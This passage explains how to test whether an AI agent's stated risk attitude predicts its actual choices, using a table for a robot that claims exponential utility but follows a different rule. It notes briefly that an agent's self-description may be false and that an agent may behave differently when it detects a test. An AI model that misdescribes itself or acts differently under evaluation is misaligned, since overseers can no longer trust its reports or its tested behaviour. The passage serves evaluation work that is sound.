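A user can test whether an agent's statement of its risk attitude is useful without settling how self-knowledge works. The agent states its attitude, and someone predicts its choices from that statement alone, then compares the predictions with what the agent chooses. If the predictions fail, the statement is wrong or too vague.

The agent's statement of its risk attitude has to be precise enough to yield predictions. "I use exponential utility with g = 0.05 per minute, applied to the whole trip" gives a definite answer for every pair of routes, whereas "I am fairly cautious" fits almost any choice at the fork.

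Someone other than the agent should make the predictions. Plunkett and colleagues describe an earlier study by Binder and colleagues in which language models, after training, predicted their own answers better than other models could. But a model can do this by working out its answer and reporting it, without knowing why it would give that answer. An agent that made the predictions could therefore pass the check even if its statement about its risk attitude were false.

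The agent should also make its choices in fresh conversations that don't contain the statement, because otherwise it may act in line with what it has just said. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' stated intentions matched their behaviour only within a single session.

Suppose a robot claims to have exponential utility with g = 0.05 but really uses the risk-weighted rule r(p) = p². The table compares its choices with those predicted by its claim and those predicted by risk neutrality.

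| Test | Predicted from the statement | Predicted if neutral | Actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual fork | Road | Bridge | Road |
| Road takes 17 min | Bridge | Bridge | Bridge |
| Road takes 45 min | Bridge | Bridge | Bridge |
| Slow crossing takes 12 min | Bridge | Bridge | Bridge |
| Bridge takes 20 or 80 min, road 35 min | Road | Bridge | Bridge |
| Robot commits the evening before, trip 20% likely | Road | Bridge | Bridge |

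The statement correctly predicts four of the six choices. Assuming neutrality predicts five, although the robot isn't neutral. Half the tests are useless because all three columns agree. A tester should therefore choose situations in which plausible attitudes lead to different choices, and report which predictions failed as well as how many. Here the failures show that the robot's caution depends on how likely the trip is and doesn't grow with the stakes, although its statement implies that it does.

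The tests should also cover the range of stakes that the agent will face. GPT-5.6 Sol could truthfully call itself risk-neutral after the token game, but it is risk-averse when millions of dollars are at stake. Its certainty equivalent for an even chance of $5 million or $15 million is about $9.2 million, so it would usually take a certain $9.5 million instead. A risk-neutral agent would choose the gamble, which averages $10 million.

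If a planner follows a fixed rule, one wrong prediction refutes a statement about its risk attitude. A language model can answer the same question differently at different times, so a tester needs to observe more of its choices. If a statement correctly predicts 80 out of 100 independent choices, the margin of error on that 80% accuracy is about 8 percentage points.

The tester also needs a benchmark for how accurate the agent's statement could be, such as the accuracy of the best rule that can be fitted to the agent's earlier choices. If a fitted utility predicts 94 per cent of new choices and the agent's statement predicts only 70 per cent, the agent's attitude can be described, but the agent has described it badly. If even the best fitted utility predicts only 60 per cent, as for one of Wang and colleagues' models, no statement about utility will do much better. The agent's most accurate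 statement would then be that its choices under risk follow no simple rule.

A company should repeat the check after each update, because an update can change an agent's decisions without changing its account of its risk attitude. The company should also compare that account with the agent's real decisions, because an agent may behave differently when it detects a test.

Even passing such tests repeatedly shows only that the agent's statement predicts its choices. The hot-food robot and the document robot choose alike at the fork, so either could give the other's reason and still pass. To find out whether the stated attitude produces the choices, a researcher has to change that attitude inside the agent and check whether its statements and choices both change accordingly.
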